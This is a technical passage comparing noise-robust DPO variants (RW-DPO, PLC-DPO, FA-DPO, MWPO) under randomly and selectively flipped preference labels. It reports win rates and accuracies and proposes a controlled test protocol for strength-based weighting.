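*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* reports a more controlled test. The researchers randomly flipped 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels in 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs, then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on them with LoRA for two passes, using three random seeds. A reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, compared the trained model's answers to 2,000 prompts with those of DPO policies trained on the unflipped labels. A win rate of 50% therefore means the model did as well as DPO without added flips.

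| Method | No added flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| cDPO, given the true rate | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| rDPO, given the true rate | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

RW-DPO's lead over DPO trained on the same labels grew from 2.8 to 20.6 points as flipped labels became more common, which is good evidence that RW-DPO resists random flips. RW-DPO's score also rose slightly with more flips, but this is probably noise, since the standard deviation between seeds was 2.9 points with 30% of labels flipped.

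After one pass, however, RW-DPO fell from 48.8% without added flips to 31.6% with 30% flipped, and its lead over DPO shrank from 11.0 to 5.2 points. RW-DPO used a stricter cut-off for these runs. Without added flips, its score after one pass was close to DPO's after two, so RW-DPO also seems to speed up learning. Because every method used the same learning rate, the test cannot separate this effect from resistance to flips.

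#### Whether the corrections reached the flipped labels

RW-DPO flagged about 30% of the flipped pairs and 11–13% of the others. Only 24% of the flagged pairs were flipped ones when the researchers flipped 10% of the labels, rising to half when they flipped 30%.

PLC-DPO's corrections were no more common on flipped pairs than on others, yet its win rates matched RW-DPO's. The researchers calculated those corrections from the final policy, which may have memorised the flips, so the corrections could have picked out flipped pairs more accurately earlier in training. Still, the equal win rates cast doubt on whether the gain comes from finding individual flipped labels.

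With 30% of labels flipped, the methods' order by accuracy on clean held-out labels was almost the reverse of their order by win rate. Accuracy was 66.9% for cDPO, 65.3% for DPO, 61.2% for RW-DPO and 61.0% for PLC-DPO. The win rates are not corrected for answer length, so longer answers could explain part of the difference between the two measures.

#### A small β can switch the strength weight off

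The RW-DPO experiment did not include MWPO or Dr. DPO. It followed a protocol from Cho and colleagues, who did test Dr. DPO. Dr. DPO's default weight matches MWPO's strength weight at α = 1. In their 57 comparisons, Dr. DPO's win rate against DPO averaged 50.3%.

The protocol's low β (0.01) may explain why Dr. DPO made so little difference. Suppose training has raised the log-probability ratio of the chosen response to the rejected one by 8. With β = 0.1, the margin is 0.8, and the strength weight is 0.69 for this label and 0.31 for the opposite one. With β = 0.01, the margin is 0.08, and the weights are 0.52 and 0.48. RW-DPO and PLC-DPO avoid the problem because they divide margins by their spread before using them.

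### Why random flips do not test the claim about weak pairs

*ROPO* (2024) describes random symmetric flips as the standard assumption in research on noisy labels. They are easy to create, but they barely affect weak pairs, whose labels are already close to random. Under the Bradley–Terry model, flipping a share r of labels at random raises the share of wrong labels at reward gap g by

r × (2σ(g) − 1)

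| Reward gap g | Wrong labels before | After flipping 30% at random | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 49.0% | 1.5 points |
| 1 | 27% | 41% | 14 points |
| 3 | 5% | 32% | 27 points |

Almost all of the added errors fall on clear pairs, where margin-based weights work best. In the RW-DPO simulations, the method flagged 98% of flipped labels when flips occurred only at gaps of at least 4.5, but 70% when the gaps could be as small as 1.5.

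*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) reports that three types of noise did similar harm at the same noise rate. Random flips might therefore be an adequate substitute for other errors when measuring harm to ordinary training. They may not be adequate for testing a weighting method, because the method also has to tell affected pairs from unaffected ones, and its success depends on where the errors are.

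### Tests in which flips depend on the pair

*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) selectively flipped labels in HH-RLHF to create a bias towards shorter responses, then trained Pythia-2.8B on the data. When at least 20% of the labels were flipped, Dr. DPO predicted preferences less accurately than plain DPO.

This is a serious concern for MWPO, whose strength weight is nearly identical. If errors follow a simple pattern, the policy can learn it. Correct labels then contradict the policy and lose weight, while wrong ones keep theirs. Relatedly, Qu and colleagues conclude from theory that when labels flip at different rates in the two directions, the correct weight depends on the noise as well as the preference, so the margin alone may not identify unreliable pairs.

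#### FA-DPO

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, designed flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO) for errors that depend on the pair. It uses logistic regression to estimate each pair's flip probability from the responses' lengths, probabilities under the policy and implicit rewards. It then puts this probability inside the logarithm of the DPO loss, as RW-DPO does with its reliability weights.

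To test it, they set up a random logistic model of the same features and flipped the label of every pair to which the model gave a flip probability of at least 80%. They adjusted the model until the share of flipped labels matched their target. For Pythia-1B, the table shows accuracy on clean held-out labels and win rates against the starting model.

| Dataset and share flipped | DPO accuracy | FA-DPO accuracy | DPO win rate | FA-DPO win rate |
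|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, none added | 68.2% | 73.1% | 67.0% | 66.9% |
| UltraFeedback, 20% | 58.6% | 69.8% | 56.4% | 66.9% |
| UltraFeedback, 40% | 51.9% | 70.8% | 64.4% | 69.8% |
| HH Golden, none added | 98.9% | 99.6% | 87.0% | 88.7% |
| HH Golden, 20% | 83.5% | 98.1% | 30.0% | 82.9% |
| HH Golden, 40% | 58.6% | 98.8% | 26.9% | 78.6% |

FA-DPO clearly learned which labels were likely to be wrong. However, it used only length features in these runs, and the flip probability had a correlation of 0.95 with the average length of the two responses. The method would be worse at identifying errors that its features do not predict.

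Before adding flips to UltraFeedback, Xu, Ye and colleagues also removed the weak pairs, those with a score difference of 0.5 or less, which cut the training set from 61,100 pairs to 42,400. The largest gains came on HH Golden, where chosen and rejected responses differ even more. On UltraFeedback, cDPO, which applies the same correction to every pair, came within 3 points of FA-DPO's win rate at both flip rates in the table.

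The UltraFeedback run without added flips included the weak pairs. In that run, FA-DPO improved accuracy by almost 5 points on a test set without weak pairs, but did not change the win rate.

#### The closest tests of weak pairs

Cho and colleagues' test with added ties came closer. With 30% ties, RE-PO, a method that reweights the recorded label and its opposite, reached a win rate of only 51.6% against DPO, 17 points below PLC-DPO. This comparison tests label correction more than weighting. In a separate experiment without added ties, a version that reduced the influence of uncertain pairs but corrected no labels averaged a 53.4% win rate against DPO, compared with 59.0% for the full method.

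Errors in Rho's film-review experiment were also concentrated on weak pairs, but the experiment weighted pairs by the gap between a reward model's scores for the two responses, not by the policy's margin.

Chittepu and colleagues applied noise that grows as two items become more alike to judgements about which of two preferences is stronger. They did not change the chosen and rejected labels.

None of these experiments flips labels mainly in weak pairs and then tests a weight based on the policy's margin. The claim that such a weight helps by protecting training from weak pairs therefore remains untested.

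### How to run a fair test

The following procedure would test that claim directly. It also suits someone who wants to know whether weighting helps on a particular dataset.

1. Score every pair with a reward model that had no part in the labelling. Check the scale of its gaps against a few hundred human labels.
2. Make two copies of the dataset in which every label agrees with the reward model. In one, flip each label with probability σ(−gap), which concentrates flips on weak pairs. In the other, flip the same total number at random. Keep the original labels as a third version.
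3. On each version, train with plain DPO, the strength weight alone, the length weight alone, both weights, and a control that shuffles the strength weights among the pairs in each batch.
4. Divide the weights by their average over the whole batch, so that no method makes larger or smaller updates merely because of the size of its weights.
5. Tune the learning rate and β separately for every method, with the same number of trials, on prompts kept apart from the final test.
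6. Repeat each method's best setting with at least three random seeds.
7. Compare the answers using a judge unrelated to both the labels and the reward model. Show it each pair of answers in both orders, and correct for length.
8. Report results separately for weak, medium and clear pairs.

Suppose the dataset divides into five equal groups with the gaps below. Both noisy copies have 24% of their labels flipped, but in different places.

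| Typical gap in the group | Flipped with probability σ(−gap) | Flipped at random |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 45% | 24% |
| 0.6 | 35% | 24% |
| 1.2 | 23% | 24% |
| 2.0 | 12% | 24% |
| 3.5 | 3% | 24% |

The two weakest groups contain 68% of the flips in the first copy and 40% in the second. A weight that beats DPO only in the second copy protects against errors on clear pairs but does little for weak ones.

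The shuffled control shows whether it matters which pair gets which weight. If shuffled weights work as well as the real ones, the gain comes from a change in the general pace of training.

#### Why β needs its own search

With many labels per pair, the strength weight leads the policy to a margin of d / (1 − α), where d is the true gap. Dividing by β gives the point where the difference between the two responses' log-probability ratios settles:

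d / (β × (1 − α))

Plain DPO with β multiplied by (1 − α) would settle at the same point as MWPO. MWPO with β = 0.1 and α = 0.6 therefore allows as much drift from the reference model as DPO with β = 0.04. If the two methods were compared at equal β, any benefit that comes only from the looser constraint would look like a benefit of the weighting.

#### Seeds, strength bands and cost

Standard deviations across seeds in the RW-DPO experiment ranged from 0.2 to 2.9 points after two passes. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two methods with three seeds each has a standard error of 1.2 points, so a gain below about 2.5 points could easily be due to chance.

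Accuracy on held-out pairs can be broken down by preference strength, but a win rate can't be broken down by the strength of the training pairs because it is computed over a set of prompts. A more direct way to test whether the benefit comes from weak pairs is to apply the strength weight only to the weakest 40% of pairs and train on the rest as in plain DPO. If weak pairs are the source, most of the benefit should remain.

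The full design needs 180 training runs, with nine combinations of learning rate and β plus three final seeds. A two-pass RW-DPO run took 3.2 hours on a single RTX 4090 graphics card, so the whole test would take about 24 days at that speed. A test on just one dataset could keep the original labels and compare plain DPO, the strength weight and the shuffled control, which would take 36 runs, or about five days.

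### Signs that the weighting has failed

Every score should be reported with the average answer length. If answers get longer while the length-controlled win rate stays flat, the policy has mainly learned to write longer answers.

The strength weight inflates margins by design, so larger margins don't show that accuracy has improved. On held-out pairs where the policy gives one response a 90% chance of being preferred, human annotators labelling the pairs afresh should choose that response about 90% of the time. If they choose it only 70% of the time, the policy has become overconfident. Accuracy should be checked as well as the win rate, since the two can move in opposite directions, as they did with RW-DPO.

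Weighting can reduce the influence of correct labels that contradict the policy, even though the policy can learn the most from those pairs. One way to check for this is to take the 200 pairs with the most negative margins and ask people to compare the responses without seeing the labels. If they agree with most of the labels, the weighting is suppressing useful corrections.

An easier version of this check uses an independent reward model. Cho and colleagues trained PLC-DPO with 20% of labels flipped, then compared unflipped pairs where a separate reward model disagreed with the label to unflipped pairs where it agreed. In 78% of comparisons, the pair with the disagreement had the higher flipped weight, when chance would give 50%. A figure near 50% would mean that the flipped weight was unrelated to whether the reward model disagreed with the label.
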